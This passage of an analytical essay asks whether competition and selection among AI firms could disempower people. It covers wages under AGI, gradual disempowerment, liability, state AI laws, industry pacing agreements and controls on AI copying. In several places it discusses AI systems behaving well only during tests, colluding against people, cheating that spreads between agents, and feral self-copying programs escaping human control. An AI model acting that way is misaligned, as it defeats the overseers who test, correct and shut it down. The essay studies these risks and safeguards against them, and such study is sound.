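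The case is weaker evidence that competition between states forced the Pentagon to reject the two limits. The reasons that Lin quotes from the Pentagon's memo concern control of the software and Anthropic's behavior, not a rival's weapons. The Pentagon had also worked with the limits for about two years and praised the product. Capability also mattered. During the case, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A later Secretary could accept the limits again. If competition between states required the Pentagon to reject them, accepting them would give some rival a military advantage, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

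## From losing market share to losing control

Suppose Brook takes all of Ashby's customers, and firms like Brook do the same in every industry. People still own Brook, buy from the shops it builds and elect the legislators who regulate it, so it doesn't yet follow that AI has beaten people. Premise 5, that what spreads deprives people of their livelihood or their control, needs further steps. People lose their livelihood only if those whom AI replaces don't find other work that pays enough and the profits go to somebody else. They lose control only if owners, customers and voters lose their influence over the firms.

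Jobs could disappear quickly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose how many people and machines to employ. If the best firms combine the two, better AI lowers the human share gradually. But if an industry already consists of all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human firms at once. Such an industry might displace few workers for years and then many.

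### Wages when AI is better at everything

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could keep well-paid work even if AI did every job better. He relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that output is highest when everyone does the work for which they give up the least. In his example, an appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200. The computing power needed for the AI appointment would earn $2,000 in electrical engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

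The human doctor keeps her job only because computing power is scarce. Once there is enough for every engineering job worth more than $1,000, the rest will go to medicine. Smith answers that abundant AI makes society richer, which creates more valuable uses for AI, so using it for one thing always means forgoing another use. He is right, but this doesn't determine how much the doctor will earn.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models wages in a world with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Employers in this world pay a person no more than a computer would cost for the same work. If the computing power to do an hour of bookkeeping costs $30, a bookkeeper earns at most $30 an hour. In the model, average wages end up higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with the economy, and labor's share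 of income falls toward zero. If computers can do 999 times as much work as people, people receive at most 0.1% of all income.

People also cannot keep an essential field to themselves. If only people ran power stations while AI expanded everything else, electricity would become so expensive that automating the power stations would be profitable too. People can keep only work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality.

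Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and wages equal the extra output from one more worker. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and AGI multiplies the workforce by 100. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, they still fall by 37%, because the amount of land stays fixed. Technology would then have to improve by 58% to return wages to their original level.

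Barnett thinks productivity growth could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers starved and labor became scarce. With AGI, wages could fall to the cost of running a machine. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

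Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about scarcity. Restrepo assumes that computing power can grow without limit, and that the amount each job needs eventually stops falling as software improves. Barnett assumes that land or energy runs short. Comparative advantage holds in both models, so it can't show which is right.

Horses are the standard example of workers who lost out despite having a comparative advantage, in their case in pulling things. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. An owner won't keep working an animal that earns $5 a day and costs $8 to keep. Smith accepts the example and points out that horses competed with other uses for city land and people's time, and that people could likewise have to compete with data centers for energy. He therefore favors legal limits on the land and energy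 that data centers use.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people differ from horses because they can use new tools, do some things that machines can't, and own the machines. AGI as Restrepo and Barnett define it would remove much of the advantage in tools and skills. Hendrycks argued that the speed at which AIs can be copied also counts against people. A reader's comment on *What about the horses* suggests that mass production was a big reason engines replaced nearly all horses, and AI is even easier to copy. People's ownership of the machines is the difference that could last.

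The evidence on jobs is mixed so far. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) cites payroll data showing that early-career employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, a decline consistent with the early stages of either scenario.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would lose much more than wages. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human labor and thought. That dependence gives people influence even when nobody is trying to use it, which is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI could gradually remove this influence, even if no AI seeks power, as firms, officials and private individuals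 each find that a machine does something better or more cheaply than a person.

Wages pay for most of what people buy, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. Firms make coffee because workers can afford it. If people lose their wages and have no other income, firms have less reason to make what people want.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is partly why governments built schools and extended the vote, and why even dictators avoid angering the families they recruit police from. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and kept order with machines would depend much less on its citizens' goodwill.

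The argument comes closest to biology when applied to *culture*. Ideas and habits spread from person to person, and those that ruined their followers used to die out with them. If AI systems also write, recommend and read, an idea could spread without healthy human followers. An early case was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now usually train the character out, which is closer to selective breeding by humans than to runaway selection.

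People may lose some influence while they still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but the people on them let the AI's values replace their own, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people care about.

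Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can spread harm as well as keep each system in check. States regulate markets and public opinion influences states, but tobacco companies also used their profits to influence both politicians and popular taste. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to win laws that make them richer still. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

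Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less control over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The claim that institutions treat people well because they need them is only partly true. Rich countries pay pensions to retired people, who do little paid work, although pensioners vote and their children pay taxes. Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Governments there have spent oil money on public jobs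 and services while giving citizens little say. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. States seem to listen to people partly because they need their labor.

### Owners who don't understand their firms

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. He sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own anything. An owner can let AI run a company without oversight and still collect the profits.

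Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, also expect investments and other income to leave most people much better off, even if wages collapse. They work on automating labor, so they have an interest in the conclusion. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI, makes a similar point about control, arguing that a human owner has no reason to let such a company spend its assets on the AI's private goals.

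An owner can make money from a firm she doesn't understand. Someone with a pension fund owns small parts of thousands of companies she couldn't name. She gets paid because auditors check the accounts, courts enforce her claim, and the fund can sell shares that do badly. These protections could also work for a version of Brook that ran itself, if someone independent could check its books. They would fail if the auditors relied on the same AI model as Brook and missed the same things. Even when the protections work, the saver has almost no say in what the companies do, so owners can lose influence long before they lose income.

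Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson, doubted that formal rights would keep their force. His example was Britain's tax office, which is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in such taxes and could spend the money, but now he has almost no control over either. Another reader objected that kings were forced to give up their power rather than losing it gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew about those executions. The example does show that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. But the people who took power from kings wanted it for themselves. If AI has no such ambitions, an owner is most likely to lose power to another person.

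Davidson reaches much the same conclusion. He thinks the economic forces described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would concentrate wealth and power in few hands rather than take them from everyone. That offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. According to another reply to Davidson, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Living off ownership is also less secure than working, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives on dividends depends entirely on the courts and the government to protect that income.

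### An economy with few human customers

Firms sell to one another as well as to people, as they do in Critch's production web. This is a reply to the common objection that firms can't prosper if nobody can afford their products. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people consume 70. If output grows to 1,000 while people still consume 70, their share falls from 70% to 7%. The other 930 units could be data centers, power stations and the factories that supply them.

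However, somebody has to want those data centers. Davidson argues that AI systems competing for work would earn barely enough to rent the computers they run on. People would then have all the spare money, so firms' purchases from one another would ultimately serve what people want. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting lead.

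That reply is correct about companies, but an economy would serve no one only if owners also never took the money out. Selection might favor this, since the firms that survive in Dutta and Radner's model keep more money in the business than their owners would like. But owners who wanted the money would still have to fail to get it.

It takes much less for an economy to serve only a few people. A small group of owners could spend their profits on land, private projects or more computing power, and governments could spend theirs on weapons. Smith mentions that growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, because markets sent resources to meet demand from richer people far away.

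### Whether people would push back

Like Shulman in the debate over the production web, Davidson expects honest AI to warn the leaders of powerful states and AI companies before they lose control. He adds that there would be few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

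One of his critics replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI can do whatever it wants, and that others would have to match them to stay competitive. That is possible, but nobody has shown that competition would be intense enough to force leaders to accept those terms, and the evidence on firms suggests that large, rich organizations can resist such pressure for a long time.

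Ordinary people might resist too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of human control but none that slows it. He expects conflict like that of 1811 and 1812, when English textile workers broke machines, or of 2023, when Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded limits on AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

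This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the outcome as automatic, but strikes work because employers need the strikers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* expects that need to disappear. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, which also weakens Davidson's suggestion that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it. A country where people keep both would be a counterexample, unless its rivals could outgrow or coerce it.

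### People who act on the AI's behalf

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) observes that people already protect AI systems and gather resources for them, which Omohundro expected AI to do for itself. Today's leading models have no single fixed goal of their own and serve whatever purposes their users have. But even though the models don't seek protection or resources, their developers guard them against theft and attack, try to stop rivals from copying them, improve their abilities, and buy them chips and electricity.

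Estep predicts that AI will gain control in the same way. He compares the process to training a self-driving car by having it watch a human driver, who does less and less until the steering wheel no longer works. His evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers who used to write code now mostly direct and review it, and once AI's work is too difficult for them to review, they will oversee it in name only.

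He doubts that natural selection explains this, because AI lacks the large, varied populations and the cycle of birth and death found in nature. But companies that failed to protect and improve their models would fall behind, so market selection can favor the behavior he describes. His account fills a gap in Hendrycks's argument by explaining how AI systems could accumulate resources without being selfish in any ordinary sense.

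However, acquiring resources for an AI doesn't give it control of them. A company that guards a model can usually still retrain or delete it. Estep's conclusion holds only if people delegate so much that they can't judge the AI's decisions, or can't switch it off without losing something vital such as the power supply. His figure for code measures who writes it, which doesn't show who decides what to build.

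Estep's preferred response is also risky. He suggests merging the major AI systems into one and continuing to merge people with AI. A single system would end selection among rivals, but if it turned out badly, there would be no other system to turn to.

### Income, influence and physical safety

The selection argument gives good reason to expect that some people will lose *income*, even if no AI is selfish. Wages would collapse generally only if AI could do nearly everything and there were a shortage of something that both AI and people need. Even then, people would become poor only if they owned little and governments didn't share the gains.

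The argument also supports the conclusion that people would lose some influence. Where speed matters, organizations that wait for people to decide are at a disadvantage, though today's evidence is about approving single steps, not running companies. The loss would be permanent only if people couldn't reverse it, either because their governments no longer needed them or because rivals would punish any country that tried. The most likely result is that most people lose influence to the few who own or command the AI. Everyone would lose influence only if those few couldn't control their own systems, so the argument would again need misalignment as a separate premise.

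The claim that people would lose their *physical safety* needs the most additional premises. Paying eight billion people $50,000 a year each would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world now produces. In an economy a thousand times larger, it would cost about a third of 1% of output, if food and energy prices didn't soar. Competition alone doesn't explain why nobody would pay so little to keep people alive, though it can explain smaller harms, such as pollution that a firm has no reason to prevent. Mass death would require war, a resource shortage that governments failed to relieve, or AI that people could no longer stop.

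## Whether law and agreements can change what is selected

Alchian's travelers ended up on whichever road had gas stations, so moving the stations would have moved the traffic too. A firm's fitness likewise depends on its surroundings, which include laws. If Brook had to compensate everyone its agents harmed, working without approvals might cost more than it saves. The selection argument therefore predicts what will spread under a given set of rules. Unsafe AI would be inevitable only if people under competitive pressure couldn't change those rules.

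Hendrycks thinks it unlikely "by default" that people will always control which AIs are fittest, but he also writes that it is possible to "escape and thwart Darwinian logic". His critic Boudry also treats the outcome as conditional. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. They disagree about how hard it is to change these conditions.

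### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several remedies and expects each to be imperfect, so he recommends combining them. If four independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous agents, only one such agent in 10,000 gets past all four. The protection is much weaker if whatever gets an agent past one check also gets it past the others.

One remedy is to choose better *training objectives*, or what developers reward during training. To show how a reward can encourage the wrong behavior, Hendrycks describes a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a child out of the Seine and later began pushing children in. To keep a single goal from crowding out everything else, he suggests that an AI simulate a *moral parliament*, in which each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. The delegates then bargain, so those who want the greatest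 total happiness might agree not to replace people with digital minds in return for a promise to make people's lives go well. He admits that this guarantees nothing, and that no objective can weed out an agent that behaves well only during tests.

He therefore adds internal safety checks. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Other tools would interpret a network's inner workings, perhaps with the help of another AI. But the networks may be too complicated to interpret, and even an AI that can't lie may believe that its dangerous plan is safe.

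Competition can favor a safeguard that customers find less burdensome than the one it replaces, although Hendrycks expects competition to work against checks like an artificial conscience. The automated check in Claude Code resembles an artificial conscience, and it spread because it was quicker than the human approvals it replaced.

The *AI Leviathan*, named after Thomas Hobbes's term for the state, is a coalition of AIs that would stop any single AI from dominating the rest. Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together against bullies. The coalition would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and its members might collude against people. Hendrycks suggests building AIs that need human well-being in order to function, but he expects AIs to evolve ways around this. Vaid's experiments give some support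 to the idea of AIs policing one another, since warnings from honest agents nearly stopped the spread of cheating in one network. But those agents had no reason to side with one another against people, so the experiments didn't test whether AIs would collude.

The last remedy Hendrycks proposes is regulation, because agents with well-chosen goals can still collectively produce a result that none of them wants. His model is the American aviation authority, which approves aircraft before they enter service. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years. However, aviation rules often followed crashes, and he thinks AI rules have to come before a disaster.

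### Making careless firms pay

*Liability* law makes a firm pay for harm to outsiders by letting victims sue, but a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose unchecked agents save Brook $2 million a year but have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, more than twice the saving. But if Brook is worth $50 million, its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year, and it will leave the agents unchecked.

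Compulsory insurance would change Brook's calculation. An insurer covering the full $5 billion would charge Brook at least $5 million a year, and Brook would restore the checks if doing so cut the premium by more than $2 million. A federal law has required American nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, although it also caps what they owe after an accident.

Insurers can charge careless firms more only if they can tell which firms are careless, and they have only a short record of accidents involving AI agents to learn from. Some harms never lead to a claim, as when an agent copies a competitor's designs unnoticed. Others, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, could be too large for any insurer to cover.

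A firm can be fined for breaking a rule even if no accident has happened and no victim has sued. But fines deter firms only if they are large compared with the gain from breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of not being caught.

### A floor for every competitor

If a precaution slows Ashby's growth by three percentage points, Ashby falls behind by adopting it alone. If the law requires the same precaution of every competitor, they all slow down and none falls behind. Such regulation removes the most careless practices from the variation on which selection acts, so it doesn't depend on making carelessness unprofitable after the fact.

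Three American states have begun to set such a floor for the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028.

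New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. A company at the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 17.5 hours, and one with $50 billion in annual revenue takes it in about ten minutes. Suppose a developer could make an extra $40 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and regulators would notice one time in four. If skipping the tests were illegal, a $1 million fine would cost the developer $250,000 on average. The fine would have to be $160 million to cancel the gain.

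That comparison understates the law's strength, because the RAISE Act mainly requires disclosure. Publishing a framework costs a large company little, so a $1 million fine may be enough to make it comply. But the fine is much too small when a developer expects news of an incident to cost it $100 million in sales. That developer has a strong financial reason to hide the incident, unless it also fears whistleblowers or the scandal that would follow if it were caught.

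Disclosure can change which models succeed if buyers act on it, and incident reports would give insurers some of the data they lack. But a developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak framework and following it. California can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Illinois's audits should make false claims riskier. But if developers can choose and pay their auditors, lenient auditors may get the most business.

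Lawmakers can also set the wrong minimum standard. In Anthropic's test, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so a law requiring a person to approve every action of a coding agent would have protected the worse safeguard from competition. Rules that specify how much harm a system may do, or how reliably a check must work, let firms compete over the best way to comply.

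Legislation is also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He says measures such as transparency laws are not enough. By November he was proposing principles for stronger legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a slower pace for the most capable models.

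### Agreeing to compete less

Companies could also agree to slow down without legislation. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that a commercial "race to the bottom" worsens AI's risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies. They claim that an agreement to slow progress is illegal because it makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any company may slow down on its own, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety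 conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver.

The plaintiffs' distinction makes sense under competition law, but it leaves companies with the option of slowing down alone, which, according to the selection argument, they would not survive. The suit cites a July statement in which senior employees at several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure, but not that a company that slowed down alone would fail.

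The plaintiffs also have a reasonable fear, because an agreement to hold back a dangerous model can look the same from outside as an agreement to hold back a better product, and both may raise profits. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A slowdown that freezes the current ranking would also benefit whichever company is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

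A public rule avoids much of this difficulty. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI. Regulation can impose the same restraint on everyone with less legal risk, but it takes longer and requires legislators to understand what they are restraining.

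On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise only as developers showed that their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among ten tokens. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model.

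Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures but sees serious drawbacks in a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems by trial and error. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning. This last objection matters most for the selection argument. If an agreement restrains one source of capability, companies that get more out of the others will pull ahead, and the agreement will change how companies compete without slowing them much.

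Publishing the figures could still help, since prompt news of a rival's progress lets firms stop safely in Fudenberg and Koh's model. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. But knowing more about a rival's position can also make a race worse, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The figures are more likely to calm the race if they come with a commitment to stop at a particular level.

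OpenAI's proposal does not yet contain one. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too dismissive, since a limit that moves only after a developer passes a hard test can hold for years. But such a limit would mean little if each company wrote and graded its own test.

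### Rule-makers compete too

Legislatures and coalitions of companies also have rivals. If New York's rules slow its economy, business may move to Texas, and if American rules slow American AI, China may catch up. Bostrom raised this objection, writing that selection would reemerge at a higher level. At the highest level, among states, no authority stands above the competitors. The same objection applies to any alliance that does not include every competitor.

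But competition between groups can favor the one with stricter rules. Suppose a strictly regulated country grows 2% a year and a lax one grows 3%, but the lax country suffers one AI disaster in a decade. The lax country ends the decade behind if the disaster destroys more than about 9% of its economy.

Many biological groups enforce cooperation and thrive. A honeybee worker can lay eggs, but other workers usually eat them, which keeps the workers raising the queen's offspring instead of competing to reproduce. Animal bodies, whose ancestors were free-living single cells, suppress tumors in much the same way. Among humans, states that could keep the peace and collect taxes have displaced most societies that couldn't.

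This history counters the claim that enforced restraint must lose, but it is less reassuring about AI. Groups that enforced cooperation won only after many other groups had failed, whereas only a few powers are developing advanced AI, and they may not get a second try. Enforcement also protects only members of the group. A well-policed alliance of AI companies could outcompete its rivals and still treat everyone else badly.

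A rule can also affect companies outside the rule-maker's borders. The RAISE Act covers models that developers deploy in New York, wherever their offices are, so a company can escape it only by giving up customers there. A country with a large market can likewise require foreign airlines to meet its safety standards before they land. Such rules can constrain companies that need access to customers, but not a rival army. To restrain each other, states have to rely more on treaties, and Hendrycks credits international cooperation with stopping several countries from developing nuclear weapons.

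Agreements work best when every competitor would prefer to stop. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave everyone worse off from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less, so a reliable treaty helps both. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases and thinks better technology could make commitments easier to trust.

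The harder cases depend on what Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*, that an agent with good values can gain power by the same methods as its rivals and differ only in how it uses that power. For example, a company that wants to fund hospitals can copy the methods of one that wants to fund yachts. The assumption fails if the winning method is one a good agent refuses to use, such as lying, or if the good agent has to spend resources on protecting vulnerable people.

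Carlsmith's extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. An agent that wants the resources for anything else, even paperclips, would agree to a slower race, but the locust has no reason to. Coordination can't solve this problem, so somebody has to prevent locusts from arising or from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this prevention, though he worries that the necessary control could become tyrannical or end growth and learning.

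Today's AI companies are not locusts, because their owners want money partly to spend it and their leaders have publicly said they would like everyone to slow down. The closest thing to a locust in the near future would be a feral program, which copies itself and has no use for anything people could offer in exchange.

### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry concentrate on that danger in their *PNAS* article. Their first recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete". They focus on reproduction because a system can do harm without being intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, has no brain but manipulates the behavior of mammals.

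They ask for absolute control because, they argue, imperfect control selects for whatever can escape it. Absolute control is unrealistic for much of today's AI, since nobody can centrally control models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Their other proposals, as summarized by The Living Library, are easier to carry out in part. They would treat variants of a model as genetic material, tracking them and handling them with care, and would change selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

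Rana and Singh want regulators to know exactly when such controls should apply. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" for AI agents, followed by explicit conditions for release. An agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without a person. Each variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and the developer would have to show in advance that the agent still shuts down on command in unfamiliar conditions. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but most of these conditions are prohibitions without numbers. This may be an advantage, since an inspector can more easily check whether an agent can rent a server than measure how evolvable it is.

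Controls on copying guard against feral AI but do little about competition between firms. Brook could meet all the conditions above and still outgrow Ashby by skipping approvals and leaving other people to bear the consequences of mistakes. Its employees decide when to start each agent, and its agents never rent their own servers.

Rana and Singh's proposal that developers keep *lineage records* would help with both problems. These records would show which instructions, memories, tools and earlier models each agent came from. Researchers could combine them with cheating tests such as Gray Swan's to see whether the variants that cheat are also the ones firms copy most.
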